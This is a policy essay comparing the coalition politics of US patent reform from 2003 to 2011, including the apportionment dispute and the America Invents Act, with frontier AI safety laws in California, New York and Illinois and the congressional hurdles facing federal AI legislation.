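# What patent reform battles reveal about industry coalitions on frontier AI legislation

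## Patent law, frontier AI law and how Congress passes or drops a bill

In American politics, patent reform means using federal legislation to change which inventions can be patented, how rivals can challenge a patent, and what a patent owner can win in court from a company that uses the invention without permission. Congress has worked on patent reform for most of the time since 2005 but has passed only one comprehensive law, the America Invents Act of 2011. It dropped almost every other broad bill, mostly because drug makers, technology companies and universities wanted different things.

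Legislation on frontier AI, the most capable AI models, is much newer than patent law. California enacted the first state safety law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. Congress has several bills before it but has passed none. As with patents, the companies the law would affect do much of the lobbying, and they disagree with one another. How useful the history of patent reform is as a guide to AI legislation depends on what each kind of law does and on how Congress handles bills in general.

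### Patents and how owners enforce them

A patent is a right to exclude others from making, using, selling or importing an invention. It does not give the owner a positive right to use the invention (Blevins 2022, *Patents and Innovation Policy*), and a product that contains one company's patented part may still infringe someone else's patent. In return, the inventor publishes a description detailed enough for a skilled person to copy the invention. Examiners at the Patent Office check that the invention is useful, new and not obvious. Protection ends 20 years after the filing date, and patents are in force for 17 or 18 years on average, according to *Patent Law* (2024), a primer by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. The office granted over 300,000 patents in fiscal year 2023.

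Owners have to enforce those patents themselves by suing infringers, usually in a federal district court. One specialised court, the Federal Circuit, hears the appeals. The owner can ask for damages and for an injunction, an order to stop infringing. The defendant can reply that its product falls outside the patent's "claims" (the sentences that fix its legal scope), or that the Patent Office should never have granted the patent. Since the 2011 act, a challenger can also make part of the second argument at the Patent Office, through inter partes review (IPR), which is faster and cheaper than a trial.

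Most patent bills would change some part of this system. Some would require apportionment, which limits damages to the share of a product's value that the patented feature adds. Some would require fee shifting, which makes the loser of a suit pay the winner's legal costs. Others would make IPR easier or harder to use, or change patent eligibility, the rule in section 101 of the patent statute on which kinds of invention can qualify for a patent.

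### Why industries want different patent laws

One or two patents may cover an entire drug. *Tailoring the Patent System for Specific Industries* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) repeats an estimate that more than 250,000 patents in force are relevant to smartphones, up from about 70,000 for mobile phones in 2000. The estimate comes from RPX, which sells help with patent risk and so has a reason to make the risk look large, and a patent can be relevant without being infringed. But even a tenth as many patents would be more than a phone maker could check one by one.

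A drug company that wins an injunction takes a copy of its own product off the market. The owner of a patent on one small phone component can use an injunction to take the whole phone off the market, and can use that threat to settle for far more than the component is worth. So phone makers want apportionment and fewer injunctions, while drug companies, whose patents cover roughly the whole product, expect to lose from both.

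Research costs push the same way, up to a point. In the policy magazine article *Courts and the Patent System*, law professors Burk and Lemley (2009) estimate that a new drug takes a decade or more and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, while many new application programs cost less than $1 million. But a new generation of microprocessors could cost over $4 billion, and a single patent protects a chip poorly because the chip combines hundreds or thousands of inventions patented by different companies. The number of patents per product explains more of the politics than research costs do.

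Surveys of companies support the split. *The Political Economy of Patent Policy Reform in the United States* (Scherer, 2007) collects the older ones. British researchers estimated how much firms would cut research if they had to license every patent at modest royalties. The estimates were 8 percent across the industries they covered and 64 percent in pharmaceuticals. A Yale team asked 650 American research managers to score ways of protecting a new product from 1 to 7. Patents against copying averaged 4.33, below being first to market (5.41) and better sales or service (5.59), but drug companies ranked patents first. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) reports similar results in Census Bureau surveys from 2008 to 2015. Around 95 percent of firms said ordinary patents were not important to them, and patents stood out only in the life sciences. The 95 percent figure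 can mislead because it gives small firms the same weight as large ones. Under 2 percent of companies hold patents, and they account for over 90 percent of private research spending.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 generally lets universities keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. Universities do not manufacture anything, so they earn from these patents by licensing them. They also sell few products that a patent owner could sue over, so weaker remedies would cost them royalties and save them very little. A rule aimed at patent trolls, firms that make no products and earn their money by asserting patents, can easily harm universities too, because the two are much alike in law.

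These interests formed two loose alliances. The patent-owner coalition wants patents to be easy to enforce, and includes drug and biotech firms, many manufacturers, research universities and some technology licensors. The patent-defendant coalition wants weaker remedies and easier challenges. Large technology firms formed its core, and retailers, banks and others joined later. By 2009, after five years of debate in Congress, Burk and Lemley could not find a single principle of reform that the industries agreed on. Drug and biotech companies wanted, among other things, to award patents to the first person to file, as other countries did, and to soften the rules that punish applicants' misconduct. Information technology companies opposed those changes. They wanted limits on damages and injunctions and a working procedure for opposing patents, but drug and biotech companies opposed these proposals.

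Burk and Lemley argue that one uniform law cannot fit industries that innovate so differently, but they reject writing a separate statute for each industry. Congress would need one for chips, one for drugs, one for software and so on, and past statutes of this type became outdated quickly because their drafters had the technology of the day in mind. The Congressional Research Service also notes that lawyers could draft patents to fall into the favoured category, and that the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, largely forbids treating fields of technology differently. Burk and Lemley would instead have the courts adapt patent law to each industry through broad standards, such as what would be obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field.

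Burk and Lemley had noticed a weak spot here themselves. In an earlier article, they observed that courts already treated biotechnology and software patents very differently, and saw no reason to think the differences were a considered response to each industry's needs. Burk (2012), in *Patent Reform in the United States*, later argued that the 2011 act could pass only because courts had settled many of the disputed points in the meantime. That is plausible, but Burk was explaining the act after it had passed, and his explanation supports his own theory.

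### What a frontier AI safety statute requires

A frontier AI safety statute requires developers of the most capable AI models to reduce or disclose catastrophic risks. Such statutes apply to few companies. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and rewritten by a March 2026 amendment, and Illinois's SB 315 of July 2026 follow the same template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, paraphrases the Illinois law's definition of a catastrophic incident as one in which a model materially contributes to mass casualties or property damage by helping with weapons, carrying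 out attacks autonomously or escaping its developer's control.

All three laws rely on disclosure. Developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state. California gives them 15 days to report an incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York's deadline is shorter.

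Requirements for independent evaluation, meaning testing or auditing by an outside body, are harder to enact. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped in later negotiations. Illinois is the first state to have one. Large developers there must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in January 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, so a company with a framework that requires little could pass.

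A law that can block a release goes further, because it lets a court or agency keep a model off the market or forbids the developer to release it. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but SB 53 has no such rule.

The last common element is liability. A state can fine a developer for breaking the statute, or people harmed by a model can sue for compensation. SB 53 uses fines, capped at $1 million per violation. SB 1047 tied its penalties to the cost of the computing used, up to 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a company with revenue above $500 million, replacing SB 1047's formula with SB 53's cap removes most of the deterrent.

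### Preemption as a ceiling and as a floor

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can decide how much state law to displace. Lawyers call this preemption. A federal floor sets a minimum that states can exceed, as many do with the minimum wage. A federal ceiling stops states from going further, as the federal rules on nutrition labels do for packaged food.

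The same federal duty could tighten or loosen AI rules, depending on whether one clause makes it a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress required every large developer to publish a safety framework and did nothing else. As a floor, that law would add a duty in the 47 states that have no frontier statute and leave the Illinois audits alone, but as a ceiling it would abolish the audits. Illinois has used the same device on a smaller scale, since its act bars cities and counties from writing their own AI rules.

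Developers argue for a federal ceiling on state AI rules on the grounds that they cannot follow many different state codes at once. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) already describes an emerging patchwork. Patent reform had no close equivalent, because patent law was federal from the start and only federal courts hear patent suits. Neither patent coalition needed Congress to replace fifty state patent codes. AI companies that want uniform rules do need Congress, so their opponents can ask for something in exchange.

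### The route through Congress

A bill becomes law if the House and the Senate pass the same text within one two-year Congress and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber overrides a veto. Along the way, one person or a minority can stop it at several stages, called veto points.

Each chamber first sends a new bill to the committee in charge of its subject, which for patents is the Judiciary Committee. The chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing and a vote, and most bills get neither. A bill can fail there without any member publicly opposing it. The commerce, science, judiciary and national security committees can all claim jurisdiction over parts of AI, so an AI bill may need the support of several chairs.

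In the House, the majority party's leaders choose which of the surviving bills reach the floor, and the Rules Committee usually sets the terms of debate and decides which amendments members may offer. A bill then needs a simple majority to pass. Members can force a vote without the leaders' consent if 218 of them sign a petition, but this seldom works.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where debate can continue until 60 of the 100 senators vote to close it, so 41 can hold up a measure that a majority supports. Even a bill with 60 votes can take days of floor time, and the majority leader has few to spare. The Senate therefore handles most of its routine business by unanimous consent, in which the leader asks whether anyone objects and a single objection blocks the request. A senator can warn the leader of an objection in advance by placing a "hold". Bills of middling importance, which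 often include patent bills, may have enough votes to pass and still never get floor time.

If the two chambers pass different versions, they have to settle on one. They can appoint a conference committee, send amendments back and forth, or agree that one chamber will accept the other's text. Groups that tolerated the House bill may oppose the Senate's. A bill that has not passed lapses when the Congress ends, and its sponsors have to start over, often with a new committee chair. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any AI bills that have not passed by then will lapse.

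If a bill had a 70 percent chance at each of five stages, and the stages were independent, it would pass about 17 percent of the time. Real stages are not independent, since a bill with wide support tends to clear most of them. Leaders can also skip several stages by attaching a measure to a bill Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, but that route depends on their support too.

### Why blocking is easier than passing

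Procedure gives opponents places to stop a bill. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson offered a reason why only some opponents organise. When a group wins a favourable law, every member gains, including those who did nothing to help. In a large group, one person's contribution makes no visible difference, so most people leave the work to others. In a small group, a single member may gain enough to make lobbying worthwhile even if nobody else helps. Interests concentrated in a few hands therefore tend to be better organised than those spread thinly over millions of people.

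AI safety statutes fit the pattern closely. The cost of an audit falls on a handful of companies that can calculate it precisely, while the benefit, a somewhat lower chance of catastrophe, is spread across everyone. Patents fit it less well. Patients and phone buyers are a scattered group, but the main fight since 2005 has been between rich, well-organised industries. Olson's theory suggests that both sides will lobby heavily but is much less useful for predicting which will win.

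Interests in patent law are also concentrated in certain states. *The Political Economy of Congressional Patent Policymaking in the Late 20th Century* (Richman, 2012) compares senators' votes in the twelve contested Senate votes on patents between 1965 and 2000 with the number of patents per person in their states. With party, ideology and manufacturing employment held constant, the predicted chance of a vote for stronger patents rose from 44 percent in the state with the fewest patents per person to 93 percent in the state with the most. The study covers only bills that reached a contested vote, however, and most bills never do.

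Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) avoided that problem in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, with more active organisations more likely to be chosen, and asked an in-house lobbyist at each to name the federal issue he or she had dealt with most recently. This gave them 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, some famous and some almost unknown. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped the participants into 214 "sides", each with a shared goal, and followed every issue for about four years.

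Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 of them after four. Of the 40 issues where it did change, 27 ended in significant change and 13 in modest change. On the 64 issues where the researchers could compare lobbying budgets, the side that spent more got its way only 52 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. Part of the reason is that wealthy groups often faced other wealthy groups. Only 19 issues had a lopsided balance of resources, and on those it mattered which side had the advantage. Defenders of existing policy with a big advantage held on in six cases of seven, while reformers with a big advantage won change in five of twelve.

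The study also found that on 22 issues, more than one side wanted change and the reformers worked against each other, while the opponents of change nearly always stood together. This fairly describes drug and technology companies in the patent debates. In the study's statistical model, a side defending existing policy had an 88 percent chance of success after two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and 29 percent when it was. I would not rely heavily on these percentages, because the administration was pushing for change on only twelve of the issues, and presidents presumably prefer fights they expect to win. One of the cases was a patent fight over letting manufacturers make cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying the patent owners. The drug industry's side had more resources, and Congress dropped the provision from a trade bill, but President Clinton then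 put it into effect by executive order.

The same data suggest Olson was somewhat too pessimistic about scattered interests. Citizen groups were the largest category among the organisations studied, 329 of 1,244, so people do organise around causes that bring them no private gain. They spend less on lobbying, an average of about $178,000 against just over $1 million for business corporations. On the 16 issues where business faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, business won nine and lost seven.

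The study sampled the issues lobbyists were working on, which may not be the most important controversies, and the researchers say it probably undercounts fights in courts and agencies, where much of patent policy is made. A weak link between money and victory also does not show that money is harmless, since existing policy may already reflect earlier lobbying. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses the book's point that money buys a part in the policy debate even when it does not buy a win. The study also followed issues for only four years. The Progressive Policy Institute, another think tank, suggests that a longer period might have pushed the rate of policy change above half. Anyone who had followed patent reform for four years from 2005, for example, would have recorded a failure, but the America Invents Act became law two years later.

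"Existing policy" also means something different in each field. When a patent bill fails, the old patent statute stays in force as the courts interpret it, whereas when a federal AI bill fails, the laws of California, New York and Illinois stay in force and other states remain free to add their own. A company that wants a federal ceiling on state AI rules is therefore asking Congress for a change, and it faces the same committees, 60-vote threshold in the Senate and legislative calendar as advocates of a federal safety law.

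## 2003–2008: Technology and drug companies split over patent damages

The campaign that led to the America Invents Act started with two expert reports, one from the Federal Trade Commission in 2003 and one from the National Academies in 2004. Drug makers and technology firms could each support much of both reports. Neither report recommended apportionment, the limit on damages that divided the two industries and stopped the main bill in the Senate in 2008.

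### What the experts recommended

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied patents because a bad one can keep competitors out of a market. Its report, *To Promote Innovation*, drew on 24 days of hearings with more than 300 panelists, according to the FTC's announcement. The commission concluded that most of the system worked well but that too many patents were questionable, meaning probably invalid or too broad. A company that faced one had to drop its research, buy a licence it might not need or go to court, where a dispute over more than $25 million typically cost each side about $4 million.

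The FTC made ten recommendations, which it summarised for a House subcommittee in *American Innovation at Risk* (2007). It wanted a new procedure for challenging granted patents at the Patent Office, and it wanted courts to cancel a patent on the balance of the evidence instead of requiring "clear and convincing" proof. It also asked for a stricter test of obviousness, more money for the Patent Office and publication of every application 18 months after filing. Its one recommendation on damages concerned the rule that lets courts triple an award when infringement is "willful". Some companies had testified that they avoided reading competitors' patents because knowing about a patent could later count against them. The FTC proposed allowing triple damages only where the infringer had received a written warning or had deliberately copied the invention.

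The National Research Council, the arm of the National Academies that advises the government on science, made seven recommendations in *A Patent System for the 21st Century* (2004). Several matched the FTC's, including the new challenge procedure and the stricter obviousness test. The report also recommended awarding patents to the first inventor to file and protecting some university research from infringement suits.

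The report proposed cutting back two defences that patent owners disliked. The "best mode" rule let a defendant challenge a patent on the ground that the inventor had withheld the best way of using the invention. The "inequitable conduct" rule let a court refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant had misled the Patent Office. Drug companies and manufacturers wanted both changes, and the Biotechnology Industry Organization, or BIO (2004), commended the report within months.

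The evidence was thin, and the committee admitted it did not know whether stronger patents encouraged innovation much beyond a few industries such as drugs, chemicals and medical devices. That was a reason for caution about strengthening patents everywhere, but the committee did not use it to argue for lower damages.

### The bills of 2005 to 2007

Representative Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 2795 in June 2005. According to the FTC, the bill included the commission's ideas for a challenge procedure, limits on willful infringement and the publication of all applications. It also covered injunctions and ordinary damages, the issues large technology firms cared about most, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on those two subjects the same month. In 2006 Representatives Howard Berman and Rick Boucher introduced a narrower House bill, and Senators Orrin Hatch and Patrick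 Leahy introduced a broad one in the Senate. None of the three bills left committee.

The Supreme Court then removed one of the main disputes by holding in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) that a patent owner who wins in court has no automatic right to an injunction. *The Patent Reform Act of 2007* (2008), the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on its next bill, gives this ruling as the reason the committee left injunctions alone. But the ruling made damages more important to patent owners, because many could now expect only money when they won.

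Berman in the House and Leahy and Hatch in the Senate introduced companion bills, H.R. 1908 and S. 1145, on April 18, 2007. Both would have adopted first-inventor-to-file, created a new way to challenge patents, restricted where owners could sue and rewritten the rules on damages. The House passed H.R. 1908 on September 7 by 220 votes to 175. According to ProPublica's *House Vote 863*, Democrats voted 160 to 58 in favour and Republicans 117 to 60 against, so both parties were divided.

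The House had already made concessions. It dropped a proposal to let challengers contest a patent at the Patent Office throughout the patent's life, and it made first-inventor-to-file conditional on other major patent authorities adopting a grace period for inventors who publish before they file. It also adopted an amendment from John Conyers, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, clarifying that judges did not have to apportion damages in every case. The Bush administration still opposed the bill as long as it kept the apportionment language, according to The Gray Sheet's *Patent reform passes House*.

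### Who joined which coalition

By the spring of 2007 each side had its own lobbying coalition. The Coalition for Patent Fairness represented the patent-defendant side. Its October 2007 letter to the Senate's leaders had more than 120 signers, including Apple, Google, Intel and Microsoft (Coalition for Patent Fairness, 2007). Bank of America, Visa, Comcast, Chevron, the National Association of Realtors, the American Corn Growers Association and the chamber of commerce of Guymon, Oklahoma, also signed. The letter came from "supporters of patent reform" as well as the coalition, so not all the signers were members. In a later filing the coalition listed only eleven members, nearly all technology companies.

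These companies complained mainly about being sued. Palm, Micron and Goldman Sachs told senators about vague letters accusing them of infringement. A company could receive several a week, and any letter might later support a claim for triple damages. Patent owners could also choose a friendly court. The Eastern District of Texas received one patent suit in 1990 and 367 in 2007. The coalition wanted lower damages, a higher bar for willful infringement, limits on where owners could sue and a cheap way to challenge weak patents.

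The Coalition for 21st Century Patent Reform, which represented the patent-owner side, had more than 40 members, including 3M, Procter & Gamble, Eli Lilly and Caterpillar, and supported reform in principle. Griswold (2007), 3M's chief patent counsel, testified for it on H.R. 1908. He endorsed first-inventor-to-file, publication of all applications, a larger role for outsiders in supplying evidence to examiners, and tighter rules on willful infringement. He asked Congress to also repeal the best mode rule and narrow the inequitable conduct defence. If it did, the coalition would accept a new procedure for challenging patents in about the first nine months after they issued. Griswold opposed the damages clause, the venue limits, an automatic right to appeal a judge's reading of a patent before trial, and new rulemaking powers for the Patent Office.

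The technology industry was divided, because companies that made products and companies that relied on licensing income could want opposite rules. The Innovation Alliance represented technology companies and other firms that relied on their patents. Filewrapper's *Coalition of over 100 companies expresses concerns over the Patent Reform Act* (2007) reported that more than 100 companies joined the alliance's letter against parts of the bills. They objected to apportionment, to open-ended challenges and to the Patent Office's new powers. A month later, about 200 companies signed a similar letter. BetaNews' *Apple, Microsoft, Intel Urge Patent Reform Act Passage* (2007) reported that software and computer firms generally supported the legislation, but Texas Instruments was a prominent exception and IBM remained undecided.

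Universities took part from the start. In 2005 the University of Wisconsin's patent foundation testified on injunctions and damages, and the provost of the University of Rochester testified on behalf of four higher-education associations. By September 2007 research universities were among the opponents of parts of H.R. 1908, according to Foley & Lardner's *HR 1908 the Patent Reform Act of 2007 Passed by House*. Because universities had no sales to lose, they could normally win only royalties in court. The Senate committee added an exception that let universities sue in their home district, but it did not affect the size of awards.

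Banks had testified for the bill, and the committee shielded them from damages on certain check-imaging patents because a 2003 law had required every bank to accept digital images of checks.

### How apportionment works

A patent owner who competes with the infringer can claim the profits it lost. Other owners claim a "reasonable royalty", the fee the two sides would have agreed on beforehand. The Senate committee cited a PricewaterhouseCoopers study in which royalties rose from 24 percent of damages awards in the 1990s to 65 percent after 2000.

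A jury usually calculates a royalty by multiplying a rate by a base, the sales the rate applies to. Courts gave juries a list of 15 factors to consider, including comparable licences, the product's profits and expert testimony. The list came from a 1970 case about plywood. The committee remarked that its own members would struggle to recite all 15 from memory.

In a hypothetical case, a company sells 20 million phones at $500 each, and one feature that infringes a patent adds $2 to the value of each phone. If a jury awards 1 percent of the whole price, the company pays $5 a phone, or $100 million, though the feature added only $40 million in value across all the phones. With apportionment, the jury would start from the $2, and a 25 percent royalty would come to 50 cents a phone, or $10 million.

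The patent-owner side reasonably replied that a royalty of 0.1 percent on the whole price also comes to 50 cents, so a large base does no harm if the rate is low enough. Five senators who criticised the damages clause in the committee's report, among them Arlen Specter and Jon Kyl, pointed out that companies negotiating freely usually apply the rate to the full sales price because it is easy to check, and agree on a very low rate for a minor part. The real disagreement was over whether jurors would set a rate that low after hearing that a product had earned $10 billion.

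The evidence on that question was weak. The Innovation Alliance reviewed jury verdicts in 93 cases from 2005 to 2007 and concluded that the existing rules worked, according to The Gray Sheet's *Damages in patent reform*. But the alliance had an interest in that conclusion, and verdicts leave out suits that defendants settle because they fear a jury. On the other side, the PricewaterhouseCoopers study found that juries awarded more than five times as much as judges, but the parties decide whether to ask for a jury and may do so more often in larger cases. A separate count found only 58 reported decisions in 20 years that clearly rested on a reasonable royalty.

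Technology firms often cited Research in Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, which paid $612.5 million in March 2006 to settle with a company that made no phones. The case is a poor argument for apportionment because Research in Motion settled while facing an injunction that could have shut down its service, two months before the Supreme Court decided *eBay*.

Under the version of S. 1145 that the committee approved, the judge would choose among three methods. If the owner had licensed the patent to enough companies to establish a going rate, the jury could use that rate. If the patented contribution was the predominant reason people bought the product, the royalty could apply to the whole product. Otherwise it could apply only to the share of the product's value that came from the invention's "specific contribution over the prior art", meaning what it added to what was already publicly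 known. The phone in the example would fall under this last method.

### Why drug makers feared a rule that hardly touched them

The rule would do almost nothing to help a defendant that copied a drug covered by one patent. In another invented example, a copied drug has $10 billion in sales and one patent covers its active ingredient. People buy the drug for that ingredient, so a 25 percent royalty comes to $2.5 billion with or without the rule. A drug company that sells its own version would normally claim lost profits instead of a royalty, and the bill did not change how those were calculated.

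Drug makers objected first to the wording of the House bill, which as introduced told courts to exclude from the royalty any value attributable to the prior art. Griswold called this "prior art subtraction" and argued that every invention is at some level a combination of old elements. A once-a-day tablet, for example, might combine a known drug with a known coating. Patients pay for the combination, but a court that subtracted the value of each known part might find almost nothing left. Griswold said courts normally compared an infringing product with competing products already on sale, because the prior art includes ideas on paper that may never have worked commercially. The Senate committee later added a sentence allowing for the extra value of a combination, but put the burden of proving that value on the patent owner.

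The phrase "specific contribution" was also new, and even the bill's supporters disagreed about what it meant. The committee explained it as the reason the patent was granted, or the "gist of the patent", and said it had an "I know it when I see it" quality. Specter, Kyl and three colleagues replied that novelty was a question for the earlier part of the trial. An infringer who had lost on validity could argue much the same points again when the jury considered damages. This worried drug companies as much as anyone, no matter how few patents covered their products.

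Many biotech companies had no product yet and relied on licensing income. Witnesses at the FTC's hearings had testified that such firms typically do the early research and then find a drug company as a partner, and that patents help them raise money. Licence fees depend partly on what a court would award if talks failed, so lower awards could mean lower fees even in deals that never went to court.

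Large drug makers also worried about deterrence. Bruce Artim, a lobbyist for Eli Lilly, told The Washington Times (2007) that lower damages would give domestic and foreign competitors more reason to copy. Griswold said that after *eBay*, the prospect of paying damages was the main deterrent left. Senators Russ Feingold and Tom Coburn warned that companies would infringe first and treat the later royalty as a business expense, which would amount to compulsory licensing.

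Supporters answered that the clause only clarified the law. The committee said it did not mean to change the standards dramatically, and described the whole-product rule as a restatement of existing law. But the patent-defendant coalition lobbied hard for the clause, which suggests it expected more than a restatement. *2007 Patent Reform* (Landers 2007), a law professor's analysis of the bill as introduced, predicted that it would certainly reduce many awards. If that was right, patent owners had reason to be wary, even if they could not say exactly which awards would fall.

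Drug makers also disliked other parts of the bill, and probably had more to lose from some of them. A company that earns billions from one patent has more to fear from an unlimited right to challenge it than from a rule on damages for phone components. Drug companies opposed a provision in the Senate bill that would have allowed challenges to a patent of any age within a year of its owner accusing someone of infringement. But the damages clause had a wider set of opponents, including manufacturers, universities, some technology firms and labour unions, so opposing it was an easier way to stop the bill.

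### Agreement on most of the bill and deadlock over damages

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved S. 1145 by 13 votes to 5 on July 19, 2007. An amendment to strike the damages section had just failed by 7 to 11. Two Democrats, Joe Biden and Feingold, and five Republicans voted for it. Specter, the committee's senior Republican, voted for the amendment and then for the bill.

The patent-owner coalition lost two closer votes on changes it might have accepted in exchange, both of which were on Griswold's list. Specter's amendment to stop defendants from using the best mode rule to invalidate patents failed by 9 to 10. Hatch proposed a much narrower inequitable conduct defence, but the committee voted 10 to 9 to replace it with Leahy's version, which Hatch and Specter said only wrote existing law into the statute. The committee sent the full Senate a bill with most of what the technology companies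 had asked for and little of what drug makers and manufacturers wanted beyond the parts that everyone supported.

Both sides agreed on substantial parts of the bill, including first-inventor-to-file, wider publication and simpler filing, but the Senate could not necessarily pass them separately. First-inventor-to-file was a high priority for drug makers and manufacturers. If Congress passed it alone, technology firms would lose their best means of getting a vote on damages, so the Coalition for Patent Fairness pressed for the whole bill with its apportionment clause. The patent-owner side also set conditions and would accept the new challenge procedure only if it won on best mode and inequitable conduct.

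The agreement had limits. After meeting companies and other interested groups in September 2007, the sponsors identified ten issues that needed more work, including first-inventor-to-file. Many were matters of degree on which negotiators could compromise, for example by shortening a period for bringing challenges, as the House did, or exempting universities from a venue rule. The damages clause was harder to settle because it depended on a phrase that nobody had tested in court. Changing a few words might move large sums from one industry to the other, and neither side could be sure in which direction. The committee conceded in its January 2008 report that the clause would need amending "yet again".

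Harry Reid, the Senate's majority leader, had called the bill a priority that January, and Leahy planned to bring a revised version to the floor in mid-April, but he and Specter could not agree on the text. Standeford (2008) reported in *US Patent Reform Stalls as Senate Negotiations Break Down* that Specter named damages as the main obstacle and complained that the language kept changing, while Leahy protested that "just a handful of words" had stopped a major bill. Reid took the bill off the schedule on April 10.

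Specter was not a committee chairman and could not have kept the bill in committee. But Reid had little reason to use scarce floor time on a complicated bill that the committee's senior Republican opposed, so Specter's refusal to agree worked as a veto even though no Senate rule gave him one.

Judicial confirmations may also have held up the bill. Specter said some Republicans wanted to delay it to press Democrats to confirm judges. But a committee aide said the Democrats had just confirmed five, and a month later Leahy and Specter were still arguing mainly about damages, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Bush Administration Presses On For Patent Reform Bill This Year* (2008). Smaller disputes were also unresolved, including whether applicants should have to search for earlier inventions themselves, as the Patent Office wanted. That could have added $10,000 to $15,000 to the cost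 of an application.

Each coalition either blamed the other for the delay or waited. The Coalition for Patent Fairness said its critics "refuse to budge an inch", and the biotech trade group praised Specter for rejecting the changes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group with no patents to license, regretted the delay because it wanted damages to reflect the actual harm. Kyl introduced a rival bill later in 2008. In his floor speech, *Patent Reform*, he called several of S. 1145's reforms uncontroversial and then turned to damages and the new challenge procedures. The full Senate never considered S. 1145, which lapsed with H.R. 1908 when that Congress ended in January 2009, before court rulings eased the dispute over damages.

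## 2009–2011: How the America Invents Act passed

Leahy and Hatch introduced the Patent Reform Act of 2009, S. 515, on March 3, two months after their previous bill had lapsed. At first it had the same damages terms as S. 1145, according to Medical Device Daily. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the apportionment clause with a milder one, which the sponsors dropped in 2011. During the same period, federal judges changed several of the rules the two coalitions were fighting over. President Obama signed the America Invents Act two and a half years after S. 515 was introduced, and it contains no rule on how to calculate a royalty.

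### How the courts took over disputed questions

The Supreme Court's *eBay* decision ended the automatic right to an injunction in 2006. A year later, in *KSR v. Teleflex*, the Court made it easier to reject or cancel a patent as obvious. Teleflex held rights to a patent on an adjustable gas pedal with an electronic sensor attached, and both parts were already known. The Federal Circuit had generally required challengers to show a specific reason why an engineer would have combined old parts. The justices found this too rigid and held that a combination of familiar parts is probably obvious if it produces only predictable results. The decision gave the FTC the stricter test it had asked for in 2003, without a new statute.

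Later in 2007, the Federal Circuit made it harder to win triple damages for willful infringement. Until then, a company that learned of a patent had to take care to find out whether it was infringing. In *Seagate*, the court dropped that duty and required the patent owner to show at least "objective recklessness", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Leahy-Smith America Invents Act*. A company that reasonably believed the patent was invalid, or that its product didn't infringe, was now fairly safe from triple damages.

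The Federal Circuit also addressed venue in *TS Tech* in December 2008, when it ordered the Eastern District of Texas to transfer a suit between two car-parts companies to Ohio because the dispute had no real connection with Texas.

Rulings on damages came later. In *Lucent v. Gateway* (September 2009), the Federal Circuit reviewed a jury's award of about $358 million to Lucent. A small date-picking calendar in Microsoft Outlook had infringed a Lucent patent on filling in forms without a keyboard. The judges upheld the finding of infringement but threw out the award, because the calendar was a minor part of a very large program and Lucent had little evidence of how much customers used it. They did not adopt the apportionment rule that technology companies had asked Congress for. They also wrote that a royalty could start from the price of the whole product if the rate was low enough, as the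 patent-owner side had argued in 2007.

The Federal Circuit helped defendants further in *Uniloc v. Microsoft* (January 2011). Uniloc's patent covered a way of registering software to prevent copying. Its expert valued the feature at $10 a copy and, following a rule of thumb common in patent trials, gave Uniloc 25 percent of that, or $2.50. For about 226 million copies, this came to $565 million. The expert then reassured the jury that the total was only 2.9 percent of Microsoft's $19 billion in sales, and the jury awarded $388 million. The Federal Circuit banned the 25 percent rule because it had nothing to do with the facts of individual cases. It also held that the jury should not have heard the $19 billion figure, since customers did not buy Windows or Word for the registration feature.

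After these two decisions, a patent owner's expert had to tie the royalty to the patented feature, and a defendant could get an award overturned if the expert had not. The decisions gave technology companies most of what they had wanted from apportionment.

### The Senate compromise of 2009 and 2010

The Senate committee gave up apportionment before either damages ruling. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Agreement Reached On Key Patent Reform Issues* (2009) describes the deal that Leahy, Specter and Feinstein announced on April 1, 2009. The deal removed the three methods for calculating a royalty and added "gatekeeper" language that Feinstein and Specter had developed. Under that language, the judge would identify the applicable legal standards and factual arguments before the jury considered damages.

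In the earlier example of a $500 phone with a patented feature worth $2, a gatekeeping judge could stop the patent owner's expert from telling the jury about $10 billion in phone sales, but would not have to make the jury start from the $2. The compromise gave technology companies a better chance of excluding weak arguments, and drug companies no longer had to worry about the phrase "specific contribution over the prior art".

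The three senators replaced the bill's venue limits with the rule from the *TS Tech* decision and tightened its willfulness clause to match *Seagate*. Using these rulings was easier than drafting something new, because lawyers on both sides had begun to see how they worked in practice. The senators also stopped defendants from using the best mode rule to invalidate a patent, a change that had failed in committee by one vote in 2007.

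The committee approved the bill by 15 votes to 4 on April 2. According to BioCentury's *Patent reform bill moves to Senate floor* (2009), the committee had met two of the biotech industry's three main objections to the 2007 bill by removing the damages language and the "second window" for challenging older patents. PharmTech's *Senate Committee Passes Patent Reform Bill* reported that both biotech companies and generic drug makers supported the result. Specter, whose refusal to agree had stopped the 2008 bill, had helped write this one.

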